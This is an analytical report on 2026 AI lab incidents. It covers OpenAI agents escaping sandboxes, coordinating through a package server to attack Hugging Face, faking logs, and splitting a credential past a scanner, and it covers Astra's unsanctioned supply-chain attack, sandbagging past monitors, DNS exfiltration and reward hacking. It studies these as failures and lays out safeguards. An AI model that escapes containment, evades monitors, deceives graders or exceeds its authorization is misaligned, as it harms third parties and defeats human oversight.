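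A common rule also needs a common measure of capability. OpenAI favours perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of a text, together with other tests. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that laboratories can hardly compare their perplexity values, and that perplexity doesn't capture improvements from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI has published the values for its own models, but they come from its internal code and outsiders can't verify them. A rival therefore couldn't check whether OpenAI had reached a shared limit.

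## OpenAI's internal models: safeguards that did not cover research runs

Company policies apply most safeguards at deployment, but a model can do damage while researchers are still training or testing it. In 2026 two internal OpenAI models escaped their sandboxes. Employees were using the first under monitoring, so the company could see what it had done and pause it. The second ran in cybersecurity tests where OpenAI hadn't switched that monitoring on. Its agents broke into Hugging Face, and OpenAI discovered the break-in roughly a week later.

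### A model that kept trying

The first was OpenAI's long-running model. Around May, the company announced that the model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a problem in geometry. A limited number of employees used the model while OpenAI monitored their sessions.

The model's escape began with two conflicting instructions. OpenAI was testing it on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, and had told it to post its results only on Slack. The contest's instructions were to submit results on GitHub, and the model followed those instead. The sandbox blocked the upload, and the model spent an hour getting out, which turned an ordinary mix-up about instructions into a security breach. Six later record entries in the contest, including one by Anthropic's Opus 4.7, cite the method it posted.

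In another session, the model split a credential in two to get past a scanner while trying to get other systems' private solutions out of the software that ran its test. It told the user in its comments what it was doing. Anyone reading the whole session would have understood this, but the scanner checked one action at a time.

During the pause that followed, OpenAI trained the model to better remember its instructions in long sessions, which it had struggled to do. OpenAI also developed a new monitor that reads the whole session. If the monitor pauses the model, the user has to review what happened before letting it continue. OpenAI also wrote new tests based on the failures.

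When OpenAI replayed old sessions with these safeguards, it rated every bad action they missed as low in severity. I think that rating deserves some doubt, because in one session the model issued a command to end every process it had permission to end on the machine, and the command did nothing only because it timed out. In another, the model tried to log in to other employees' machines without a good reason. OpenAI restored limited access anyway, and as of July 20, several weeks later, it had seen no serious circumvention of the safeguards.

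OpenAI concluded that no fixed set of tests can anticipate everything a model will do, so a company also has to learn from limited, monitored use. David Robinson, who later left his job as a safety transparency lead at OpenAI, objects that fixing problems only when they emerge practically guarantees failures, according to Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company's safety culture is broken*. He wants AI companies to learn from nuclear engineering and aviation, where engineers plan for failures and build in redundancy. The long-running model partly supports OpenAI's view, because its failures were fairly small and people were watching for them, but a company can't learn this way from runs it doesn't monitor.

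OpenAI published its account of this model on July 20, the same day its staff found evidence that other internal agents had attacked Hugging Face.

### From shared notes to the attack on Hugging Face

These agents worked in sandboxes, many of which had no direct internet connection. The agents often needed to install software, so OpenAI let them download it from an internal server running Artifactory, a JFrog product. The server could reach the internet, and many research runs shared one login for it.

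OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* of August 26 traces the attack to tasks that agents couldn't finish. On May 8 an agent in a training run had to fill in a spreadsheet from online files it couldn't open. It tried to break into the package server to reach them, failed, and happened to leave a file behind. On May 12 another agent, which was missing a database file, left a note on the server asking others to upload it. The next day more agents found such notes and began adding their own. OpenAI had meant these agents to work separately, but they could now communicate through the server.

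By May 26, agents had got the server to make internet requests for them, partly by using tips from the board. Around that time, an internal OpenAI team noticed an agent using the board, along with several cases of forbidden internet access, but the activity continued.

On June 26, agents gained administrator rights on the server while taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can write working attacks on flawed software. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day. Responders traced the alert to the test and saw that agents were using the server as a message board and as a way into the network, but the staff on call advised that the run could continue. On July 4, the agents used the server so heavily that it became unavailable.

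OpenAI opened a security incident on July 5. Its responders found the administrator-level break-in, took the server offline, removed the shared login and closed the route the agents had used. The rebuilt server started without the old messages, and tests resumed on July 7. Just after midnight UTC on July 8, agents reached the internet again, this time through a different flaw. The earliest test runs that outside investigators later examined had started about three hours before. By the afternoon the agents had a new message board.

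On July 9 the agents took over a test application to use as a base. A customer of the cloud company Modal had been running it without a login. On July 10 one agent found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials in a public dataset and shared them on the board. Early on July 11 an agent uploaded a dataset that made Hugging Face's servers reveal internal credentials, and by the afternoon agents were running their own commands there. In less than 13 hours they went from a single server process to administrator-level control in several groups of servers. They ran code on 41 production servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

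Early on July 12, the agents coordinating the attack stopped running, for reasons the outside investigators couldn't determine. Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents on July 13 and disclosed the attack on July 16. The next day, OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected its data.

Agents had also attacked OpenAI's infrastructure. At 12:03 on July 19 a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity on the research network, and staff began stopping the test runs at 17:37. In those five and a half hours, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool. On July 20 responders found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, and Hugging Face confirmed it had already replaced two of them after the attack. OpenAI told the public about the incident on July 21.

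OpenAI therefore discovered the attack on another company only because its agents had also attacked OpenAI. Hugging Face had come across the name of OpenAI's server in its own investigation, so it might eventually have made the connection.

### What the outside investigators found

OpenAI let two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research work on its premises for six days. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between July 8 and July 13, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Roughly 95% of the attackers ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be very persistent and never meant to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI offers to customers.

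The investigators also found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how a grader they expected to face worked, so that they could fool it. This corrected a common account that they wanted to steal the test's answers. They didn't need to, because within four hours they had found a way to produce the right answer to any task, as Greenblatt (2026) writes in a summary under the same title. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and concluded from it that a grader would also check how they had got each answer.

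OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the agents could have gotten full marks just by submitting their answers. If an engineer had asked beforehand what an agent could gain by attacking Hugging Face, the correct answer would have been "nothing", and the engineer might have wrongly concluded that there was no danger.

Many of the tasks were probably impossible. Before the incident, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks (22%), yet these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. ExploitGym's developers knew that some tasks might have no solution, but could not tell which.

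The agents also influenced each other. Wijk and colleagues found that over 90% of the 533 agents already active on the board before the attack joined it, although many had noted in their reasoning that it was outside their task. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes one agent that held back from running code on Hugging Face's systems because nobody had authorized it. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent took this as authorization. A few agents refused to take part, and one called the attack "clearly unethical" in its reasoning. Alignment training may partly explain those refusals, but it wasn't enough to contain the group.

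OpenAI set the dates and agreed the seven questions that the investigators could study, and it could remove non-public information from their report. The investigators couldn't run the research model, and they didn't examine how training had produced the behaviour, how well the safeguards worked or whether OpenAI's own account was accurate. They also had far too much text to read, so they gave most of it to GPT-5.6 Sol, which some of the attackers also ran on. They warned that the model had made mistakes and that they couldn't rule out deliberate deception.

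In *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, Jackson and Ford (2026) called the limits of the investigation "terrifying". According to The Decoder, METR itself thinks a thorough investigation requires more, including running every model involved, interviewing staff and searching the training data for similar incidents. The investigators did speak to nine researchers and read about 1,300 transcripts, so there is some independent support for the numbers of agents and messages, but none for OpenAI's claims about what its monitors would have caught.

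Those claims are harder to assess because the investigators found that agents had faked the results of some of their own actions in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total, while practising ways to deceive the grader. OpenAI writes that no tampering it observed had changed the logs that its graders or monitors see. That is hard to reconcile with the finding unless the monitors read a different record from the one OpenAI gave the investigators. The fakes were small and obvious, and the agents' preparations for them were visible in the transcripts, but the agents were learning to falsify the record that monitors depend on.

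### Why the tests ran without the usual safeguards

OpenAI had a good reason to switch off its classifiers when it ran ExploitGym, because it wanted to find out how much damage its models could do at their best. Classifiers are programs in its products that detect and block dangerous requests. Suppose a model can solve 60 of 100 hacking tasks, and the classifiers block all but 5 of those 60. With the classifiers on, the model would score 5, and the company might decide that it needs little protection. But anyone who got around the classifiers or stole the model would have a tool that can solve 60.

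Running a model without classifiers or a monitor makes containment much more important. Suppose classifiers, a monitor and a sandbox each stop 90% of dangerous attempts and fail independently. One attempt in 1,000 then gets past all three, compared with one in ten when only the sandbox is in place.

The number of attempts also matters. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in July, and some of them ran for days. If each of 20,000 agents had a one-in-10,000 chance of finding a way out by itself, the chance of at least one success would be about 86%. These agents were copies of a few models, so their chances weren't really independent, but they shared a message board, so one agent's success could help all the others.

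OpenAI also gave some agents far more reasoning time than its products allow, to measure their maximum capability. The agents that reasoned longest were the most likely to find and use the message board. The long runs and very hard tasks that make a capability test more informative therefore also made an escape more likely.

The company had tested its sandbox and considered it secure. The agents escaped through the package server, which they could use from inside the sandbox, by exploiting flaws that even JFrog didn't know about. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers think better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents improve. Agents from other laboratories have also escaped from tests, and Fortune counts more than 100 such incidents across the industry, according to Financiarul's *Agenții OpenAI ar fi atacat Hugging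 Face*.

### The safeguards OpenAI could have kept

OpenAI ran the tests with the classifiers off to get an accurate measurement, but it also left out several safeguards that would hardly have affected the scores.

| Safeguard | Would it distort the test? | In the July tests | OpenAI's later finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifiers that block dangerous requests | Yes | Off | Would have flagged the agents' output as unsafe |
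| Standing instructions and tool software from OpenAI's products | Perhaps slightly | Simpler research versions | Can cut the tendency to compromise infrastructure more than 100-fold |
| A second model that reviews risky actions | Hardly, if it blocks only actions outside the task | Off | Would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in the sessions tested |
| Monitoring of the agents' written reasoning | No, unless it stops a run | Off | Would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in |

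A model can show how well it attacks the assigned program even if its instructions forbid it to attack anything else. A monitor affects the test even less, because it only reads what the agent writes and does. OpenAI already ran such monitors on many frontier RL runs, but it didn't make clear whether they covered the May training runs where the message board began.

When OpenAI later replayed the incident, its monitor raised the alarm at a point more than 30 hours before the break-in. According to Business Today, this was about 30 minutes after the agents escaped from their sandbox. These times fit an escape late on July 9, when an agent got past the network controls, but agents had first reached the internet just after midnight on July 8. If OpenAI counted from July 9, its monitor would have missed almost two days of forbidden internet access before raising the alarm.

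For its review, the company had also tuned the monitor to recognise the kinds of behaviour seen in this incident. A monitor running in July would have had to detect them without that tuning. Staff would also have had to act on its alerts. When OpenAI received an alert on June 27, two weeks before the attack, the staff on call let the run continue even though responders had found the message board.

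The 100-fold reduction comes from a test that OpenAI designed after the incident. The company calls these experiments preliminary, and nobody outside it has confirmed the figure. A 100-fold reduction would have cut the 700 attackers to seven. Seven might still have been enough, because a single agent found the first credentials and worked out how to make Hugging Face's servers reveal more. But seven agents would have had few others to learn from, so the real effect might have been larger than 100-fold. Even a tenfold reduction would have been worth having, since OpenAI had already built these protections for its customers.

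The EU's AI Act has a similar gap. It requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents and secure their infrastructure, but The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* points out that these duties begin only when a developer puts a model on the market. OpenAI never did that with the research model behind most of the attack.

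### What training had rewarded

The agents had learned some of their behaviour in training. When OpenAI reviewed old training runs, it found tasks in which an agent had earned a reward by breaking the rules. In one, the agent had to recreate a software library by sending it inputs and studying the outputs. The agent found a flaw that gave it access to the library itself, and copied the code into its answer. In another, the agent had to publish a post showing a particular time, but the page offered no way to set it. The agent gave itself full control of the machine and changed the time.

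RL makes a model more likely to repeat whatever earned a reward, so each of these successes taught the model to look for a way round the next obstacle. Some of the tasks had no legitimate solution because OpenAI had set them up wrongly, as with the spreadsheet in May. The company runs too many training tasks to check that every one works. An agent gets nothing for working honestly on a broken task, but may get full marks if it breaks out.

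OpenAI measured how these behaviors developed during one of the research model's training runs. Agents increasingly probed their surroundings as training went on. The overall rate of unauthorized communication stayed about the same, but serious cases, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply, so counting messages alone would have missed the change.

OpenAI had also trained its models to work in teams, using an official tool for exchanging messages. It believes they generalized from this tool to improvised channels because cooperation had worked well in training. The research model also got practice from the first message board, which was running during part of its training. OpenAI deleted the messages when it rebuilt the package server in July, but the model kept whatever it had learned from using them. This may be why a new board appeared within a day of the tests resuming. It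 is also a strong reason to have containment working before training starts, because a model trained in an environment with gaps can learn to look for them.

The scoring of the July test gave agents no reason to stop either. According to Financiarul, citing a Fortune article, the computer scientist Brad Knox and two co-authors found that an agent caught cheating received the same failing score as one that admitted it couldn't solve the task. If cheating succeeds with probability *p* and earns a reward of 1, and getting caught brings a penalty *c*, then cheating loses on average only if *c* is greater than *p*/(1 − *p*). With a 10% chance of success, a penalty of about 0.11 would be enough. With no penalty, any chance of success makes cheating worthwhile.

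Knox thinks this was probably one cause of the behaviour. A test score doesn't change a model the way a training reward does, so the scoring could matter only because the model had already learned to pursue high scores. OpenAI is now adding training tasks that reward a model for recognising that a task is broken, asking for clarification or stopping safely.

OpenAI hasn't published the exact instructions it gave the agents (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). Wijk and colleagues saw them and found that they clearly told each agent to use only the assigned flaw and warned that any other approach would fail. The agents put enormous effort into getting round this rule, so clearer wording probably would not have prevented the attack.

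### Why the warnings did not stop the runs

Sabin (2026) reports in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on others. The internal team saw the message board and the internet access more than six weeks before the attack. The June 27 responders also saw the board, but the leaders of the July 5 response either didn't know about it or didn't understand what it meant.

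OpenAI treated the incident as a server break-in. It found the flaw, fixed it, reported it to JFrog and restarted the tests. This is a sensible way to handle an outside attacker, but the attackers were the agents being tested, so restarting the tests let them back in.

It is less clear why the staff on call in June thought the run could continue. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, complains that OpenAI's report contains none of its employees' reasoning. The alert may have looked normal for a hacking test. It was about agents scanning the network for openings, which is suspicious in an accounting program but fairly ordinary for a model whose job is to attack software. If so, responders need a list of the systems each test is allowed to attack, so they can tell a permitted attack from a forbidden one.

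The New York Times reported on September 29 that two OpenAI employees had emailed executives months before the Hugging Face attack to say that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during testing (reproduced in Marcus, 2026, *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*). The executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so that the models could be released on time. According to the employees, OpenAI added no security measures.

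The Times saw some of the messages, but the employees spoke anonymously and the full exchange isn't public. A general warning about monitoring is also different from a report that agents are breaking out. Still, if the account is right, better communication between teams wouldn't have been enough, because the people with the power to extend the monitoring had heard that it was inadequate and prioritized the release schedule. OpenAI wrote in its technical report that some early signals "could have" led to an earlier response, but in its blog post of the same day it wrote "should have".

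OpenAI has since paused some training and tightened its security, and it now monitors all frontier RL runs and tests. After one of the most severe alerts, responders now have 30 minutes to establish that it is false. If they can't, they are expected to pause the run. In June, responders who were unsure had leaned towards letting the run continue.

In the September case in which the automatic stop failed, the wider monitoring still flagged the model within 15 minutes, and a person was looking at the alert three minutes later.

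## Astra: development slowed until safeguards were ready

OpenAI was still repairing its research systems after the Hugging Face attack when it found a second reason to slow down. On the night of August 6, 2026, it concluded from its latest tests that it couldn't rule out that an unreleased model called Astra had "Critical" cyber capability, the highest level in its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI announced this the next day and said Astra had played no part in the attack.

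OpenAI had released the first model it treated as "High" in cybersecurity only in February, about six months before it faced the "Critical" level. It had not yet published the safeguards that "Critical" would require. On August 7 it set stricter security rules and paused all work with Astra that didn't meet them, while the rest continued. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) noted that this could be the first time a frontier laboratory had committed to slowing one of its models over cyber risks.

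The company took until September 1 to confirm the level. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the evidence. Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Its training data might have included information about those flaws, so OpenAI built a new test from 20 serious flaws that became known more recently in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Astra succeeded much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol, needed far less output, and used two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led tests, it broke out of a hardened browser through a prepared web page. It also went from an ordinary account to full control of a hardened operating system.

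### What OpenAI paused

Several pauses overlapped that summer, and they ended at different times.

| Work | What OpenAI did | When it resumed |
|---|---|---|
| Research runs in which frontier models could run code or use internet-connected tools | Paused right after the July incident | Job by job, under new controls |
| RL on the latest models meant for release | Halted for two weeks | By August 18, on a smaller scale |
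| Astra work that didn't meet the new security rules | Paused on August 7 | Job by job; many were still waiting on August 18 |
| The largest planned RL run | Held back | August 28 |
| Some small experimental training runs | Held back | Still waiting on September 1 |

OpenAI had never before paused parts of its development over safety concerns, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). It is hard to say how much of the pause the threshold caused. The company told reporters that the new safeguards were not a direct reaction to the Hugging Face attack, but it had stopped the first research runs before it suspected that Astra might be "Critical". Its engineers discovered the attack on July 20, so they had been working on better isolation for more than two weeks when the warning about Astra came. Without the attack, they would probably have started later,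 and the pause for Astra might have been longer.

### The conditions for restarting

The new isolation rules apply to any job that runs code written by a model. They also cover software that only processes a model's output, because the output could contain an attack on the program that reads it. For example, a grader that opens a file written by the model needs its own sandbox.

OpenAI set a network rule that breaking into one job or supporting service must not be enough to reach the internet or another internal network. The package server in July had not met this standard, because agents that controlled it could use its internet connection. OpenAI removed shared services that might have similar flaws and reduced standing privileges (access rights that stay active when nobody is using them). It also began using its own models to attack these boundaries continuously. The strictest rules apply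 to Astra and all cyber-related work.

Each job had to move to the new environment separately, and OpenAI moved safety and alignment work first. This order made sense because researchers needed to study how the model behaved before the largest run could start, and moving product work first would have delayed them by weeks.

OpenAI made monitoring compulsory for all RL training and evaluations in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. From August 7, it extended this to every use of Astra with tools, including ordinary work by its staff. It aims to send an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring system detects something worrying. Responders then have another 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm before pausing the run, so an agent could keep running for about an hour, plus however long detection took. The July agents took almost 13 hours to spread through Hugging Face's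 servers, so an hour would have been soon enough then, but it may not be for a model that works much faster.

The last condition, stronger evidence of alignment, is the vaguest. OpenAI first trained on a smaller scale to see how the model behaved before restarting the largest run. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), which accompanied the release, also describes a new evaluation that can block a model from internal use. But none of the company's announcements between August 7 and September 1 gives a passing score for alignment. OpenAI relied on its own judgement to decide whether its model had behaved well enough to go on training, whereas an engineer can check whether a job has an internet connection.

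### The price

If a training run used all its computing power to generate output, the roughly 20% that monitoring adds would lengthen a 60-day run to 72 days on the same machines. The real slowdown is smaller because RL also uses computing power to update the model, and those updates need no monitor of this kind. OpenAI says the overhead varies a lot between jobs.

OpenAI says the engineering work caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", but did not say how much it cost. Release began on September 3, which was 27 days after the first announcement. The actual delay may have differed from those 27 days, because OpenAI had not published a release date and spent part of the time on tests it would have run anyway.

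The safeguards also affected customers. OpenAI put a monitor on all outside use of Astra with tools, and expected it to interrupt some legitimate work, especially long tasks. In ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex, users may be able to review a paused action and continue, but if another company's software started the task through OpenAI's API, the task stops. At first only a small group of testers could use Astra's most advanced cyber abilities, so many network defenders had to wait for them.

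### Whether safety came first

Astra's public release mostly waited until safeguards were ready. OpenAI first strengthened its filters, trained Astra to refuse more dangerous requests and restricted access. In OpenAI's tests of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. This is a large improvement but not enough by itself. Someone with ten different jailbreaks, each with an independent 8.5% chance of working, would have about a 59% chance of getting at least one past the model. The filters and account checks therefore have to catch many of the requests that Astra fails to refuse.

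Inside OpenAI, the capability came first. The company recognised a possible "Critical" level by testing a model it had already trained and was using, and only then required monitoring of every use with tools. Nobody outside the company knows how long Astra had been able to carry out such attacks. If an agent had escaped or a thief had copied the weights in July, the decision of August 7 would have come too late. The framework's rule on safeguards during development can't protect anyone until the company notices that a model has reached this level.

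OpenAI timed its safeguards better for the next models. It held the largest run, which was for future versions of Astra, until August 28, so the new isolation was in place before that run could add any capability. The monitoring rule also starts at the level of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had rated "High", so a stronger successor gets a monitor from its first run with tools, even if nobody yet suspects that it is "Critical". This effectively sets the trigger well below the danger, which the company's policy had failed to do.

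The speed of the work deserves some suspicion. OpenAI declared the safeguards sufficient on September 1, 25 days after its first warning and in the same post that confirmed the level. Anthropic took about seven months to get from published plans to working ASL-3 safeguards. OpenAI could reuse a lot, because it had improved its cyber filters with every release since February. But it also wanted to release the model, and it judged for itself whether "sufficiently" had been met.

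### Two tests with opposite results

OpenAI's best evidence that Astra itself had become safer came from an experiment with decoys. OpenAI took the hardest tasks from ExploitGym, the test its agents had been taking in July, and placed tempting targets in the simulated infrastructure around them. GPT-5.6 Sol went after these decoys in 56% of tests. Astra never did, and it still solved some of the tasks legitimately.

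On September 28 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, published a much less reassuring result. *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes tests AISI ran before the release. In a supply-chain attack, the attacker plants malicious code in software that the real target will later install. Nobody asked Astra for such an attack, but it completed one in 29.2% of its runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% and the older GPT-5.5 never did, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026).

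| | OpenAI's decoy test | AISI's simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Assigned task | The hardest ExploitGym problems | A cybersecurity evaluation |
| What counted | An attempt to reach a decoy in the surrounding infrastructure | A completed attack on software outside the permitted scope |
| Safeguards | Unable to block anything | Cyber classifiers off |
| Astra | 0% | 29.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 56% | 6.3% |

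The missing safeguards don't explain the disagreement, because safeguards couldn't block the model in either test. Both tests measured what the model would try if nothing outside it intervened, so neither percentage is an estimate of what customers will see.

OpenAI counted attempts, while AISI's percentages count successes, which require skill as well as willingness. If two models each tried an attack in 30% of runs, and the stronger one finished 97% of its attempts while the weaker one finished 21%, their success rates would be about 29% and 6%. Astra is much better at hacking than its predecessor, so skill may explain some of the gap. It probably doesn't explain all of it, since AISI also found that Astra carried out a range of forbidden attack activities more often than the older models.

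The opportunities also differed. OpenAI's decoys repeated a failure the company already knew well, and it had trained Astra to respect security restrictions. AISI offered a longer and less obvious route. Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain* reports that Astra received a summary of earlier failed attempts and then proposed an attack outside the test. Astra chose a third-party program, wrote malicious code for it and invented several people. One sent harmless improvements to win the trust of the program's reviewer, and others posted supportive comments. Astra also used fake accounts to argue against security reviews that had correctly found a problem. A model can learn not to enter an unlocked server without learning that an attack like this is also forbidden.

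AISI then rewrote the instructions to limit the scope to the listed, local systems. Astra still occasionally completed an attack. So clearer instructions helped but weren't enough, which fits what Wijk and colleagues found about the July agents.

Astra often asked for permission before attacking, which the two older models never did. An automatic reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes treated this as approval, even when its reasoning noted that a person probably hadn't written the reply. The requests are somewhat encouraging, because a person reading them could have said no. But people give agents long tasks so that they don't have to read along, and many will have set up a similar automatic reply.

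Both results are uncertain. In AISI's test, another AI model simulated the whole environment, and AISI considers the main limitation to be that Astra may have noticed this. A model that suspects a simulation might behave better to make a good impression, or worse because it thinks nobody can be hurt. The same doubt applies to OpenAI's simulated decoys. The strength of a zero result also depends on the number of tests. Fifty tests with no attempts would still be compatible with a true rate as high as about 6%.

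I would give AISI's result more weight in deciding how to contain the model. A safeguard has to hold in situations where the model behaves badly, and AISI found such a situation. The decoy test is useful because it shows that OpenAI fixed a specific failure, but it is weak evidence about failures OpenAI hadn't thought of.

OpenAI also reported a problem with its monitoring. Astra is better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling its written reasoning and less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers told it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly on a test without detection, and it sometimes completed sabotage tasks unnoticed. OpenAI had found no sign of hidden messages in the reasoning. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra drew about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor, but that drop could result from better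 behaviour or from reasoning that reveals less to the monitors.

### The September escape

On September 20 a research model got around its network restrictions during training. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room* explains that the model contacted an outside chatbot through DNS, the system that looks up the numerical address for a name such as example.com. Firewalls often let these lookups through because little else works without them, but the name can carry a message. If a program looks up "what-is-the-answer.example.com", the computer in charge of example.com receives those words and can put a reply in the record it sends back.

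This happened 23 days after OpenAI had restarted its largest run under the new rules. Those rules were meant to stop a single compromised job from reaching the internet on its own, but one configuration error was enough to give a model limited access. The monitor caught it quickly, but the automatic stop then failed. August's work had therefore made the escape much easier to detect but had not prevented it.

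OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models, its second such pause in three months. It also held back GPT-6.1 Astra, the next version of the model, and later cited that decision as an example of taking more time to meet its safety standards. Punto Informatico links the delay to concern that existing protections might not be enough for future models. Holding back a finished model protects the public from misuse but does not limit what the model can do inside the laboratory, so the company also needed the training pause.

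### Safety cases for training runs

OpenAI published its guidelines for safety cases in frontier RL training on September 28, the same day as AISI's report. Two years earlier, *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) had already proposed that developers should be able to explain why a system is safe enough to develop, as well as to deploy.

A safety case breaks a claim into parts that people can check. For example, the claim that a run won't seriously harm anyone outside the laboratory could rest on three others: the model can't reach the internet, staff would stop it in time if it did, and it rarely tries. Failed escape attempts by other strong models would support the first. For the second, engineers could show that a monitor raises an alert within 15 minutes and that the stop works. Behavioural tests would support the third.

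Writing this down makes some weaknesses easier to see. A reviewer in early September could have asked whether anyone had tested DNS or triggered the automatic stop in practice. The document only helps if somebody asks such questions. A reviewer could also have approved it with the August network rules listed as evidence, and it would have been wrong a few days later.

卜 reports that, under the guidelines, the managers responsible for a run would be judged in their performance reviews on its safety case and on how incidents were handled. The company would also have to track where it had used a misaligned model's output, for instance to grade or train another model, so that it could remove the effects. The Indian Express adds that agents' transcripts should go into storage that nobody can later edit. This would prevent later tampering, but it wouldn't reveal that an agent had faked a result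 in the first place.

The guidelines cover only RL training, and a safety case for training provides little evidence about what the finished model will do with an employee's files and passwords.

In November OpenAI connected these documents to Control Room, its central stop mechanism. Raj reports that every research job that uses a model as an agent must now have an approved safety case. Each job also has an identification number, so a monitor can order Control Room to stop only that job. Stopping it can take up to 35 seconds because the system briefly stores earlier permissions to handle the number of requests. In September, staff had needed about two and a half hours.

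OpenAI also checks for models running outside the system. Control Room cannot check whether the safety case is good. OpenAI had called full safety cases an aspiration only six weeks earlier, so some of the first ones were probably much less rigorous than an aircraft manufacturer's.

### Since October

OpenAI resumed training its most advanced models on October 1, eleven days after the escape, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The models now train without access to the live internet. During the pause, teams of agents tried to break out of the new environment. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* reports that they escaped from hardened virtual machines, found new routes to the internet, and communicated between tasks that should have been separate. OpenAI fixed the flaws before it restarted training.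 One was in Brotli, a widely used data compression program. Its developers had corrected the underlying error in February but had not released a new version, so the test also helped many companies that have nothing to do with AI training.

On October 22 METR and Redwood Research reported several further vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems, which they had found in a pilot review earlier in the year. One could have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the reviewers it had patched everything that affected its production safeguards, but they hadn't verified the repairs. The findings matter for the whole approach, since OpenAI had let training resume partly because it trusted its monitors.

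ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI signed agreements with four outside evaluators in November. METR will examine alignment and monitoring on the company's largest RL run. Apollo Research will study whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether safeguards would detect it. OpenAI had already promised independent assessments in an agreement with the White House. It was also under legal pressure from California, which sued the company the same week as the evaluator agreements over what the state's attorney general called a loss of control, citing 80 incidents.

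Astra's capability kept growing in the meantime. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), published on December 1, covers attacks on Zero Energy, a simulated company network that AISI built to be hard to break into, with no deliberate way in. Both models took over the network in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives the median cost of a successful attack as $429 for GPT-6 Astra and $168 for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, which needed 15.4 hours instead of 42.6. The models had their safeguards switched off, no people were defending the network, and a mistake in its router gave the models a better starting point than AISI had intended. Even so, the result supports OpenAI's decision to treat Astra as "Critical".

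The rules for that level are still hard to find in one place. OpenAI promised on August 18 to revise the Preparedness Framework, and at the end of September it was working on a framework for its new training practices. It rewrote its Model Spec on October 29, but CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* shows that this document describes how models should behave. The Model Spec doesn't set the safeguards that must exist before a run. By early December OpenAI did not appear to have published a new Preparedness Framework. It had put many of the missing requirements into blog posts and its own software. They may work well there, but outsiders still had no single text to check the next "Critical" model against.

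InfoCom reports that Altman and Brockman proposed shared capability limits around the same time, and wanted the test for passing the first limit to focus on whether people can still monitor the model. OpenAI has found that monitoring gets harder as models improve. If companies adopted such a test, Astra's less revealing reasoning would count against letting its successors grow more capable, even if they behaved well in every other evaluation.

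## Anthropic: tests without safeguards and repairs to training

Anthropic began tightening its internal security months before OpenAI did, but the changes did not cover the tests that outside partners ran on its models. In April 2026 it withheld a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, from general release. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes the model as the company's most capable so far, and TechRadar quotes an Anthropic researcher who wrote on April 7 of "limited-releasing" it. In an earlier test, staff told the model to try to escape from a sandbox, and it did. According to Tech Newsday's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos model escapes test sandbox during testing* (2026), it then went beyond its instructions and posted details of the escape online.

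In early April, Anthropic's security team started a company-wide effort that took priority over other work, including research, where necessary. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the company's exposure to attack was growing faster than its defences. Well-funded thieves might try to steal Mythos, and employees were running more autonomous agents than the old access controls could handle. Engineers cut the number of accounts with permanent access to model weights, retired shared internal services, and set the computing clusters to block outgoing traffic by default. OpenAI made some similar changes in August.

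About 150 product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy. Some researchers left pretraining and RL to work on safeguards, and product teams stopped building most new features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its old work, and most had done so by early summer. This is a fairly good example of building safeguards before an accident forces a company to. But the account is Anthropic's own, published a month after the company disclosed several break-ins, when it had strong reason to stress its earlier work.

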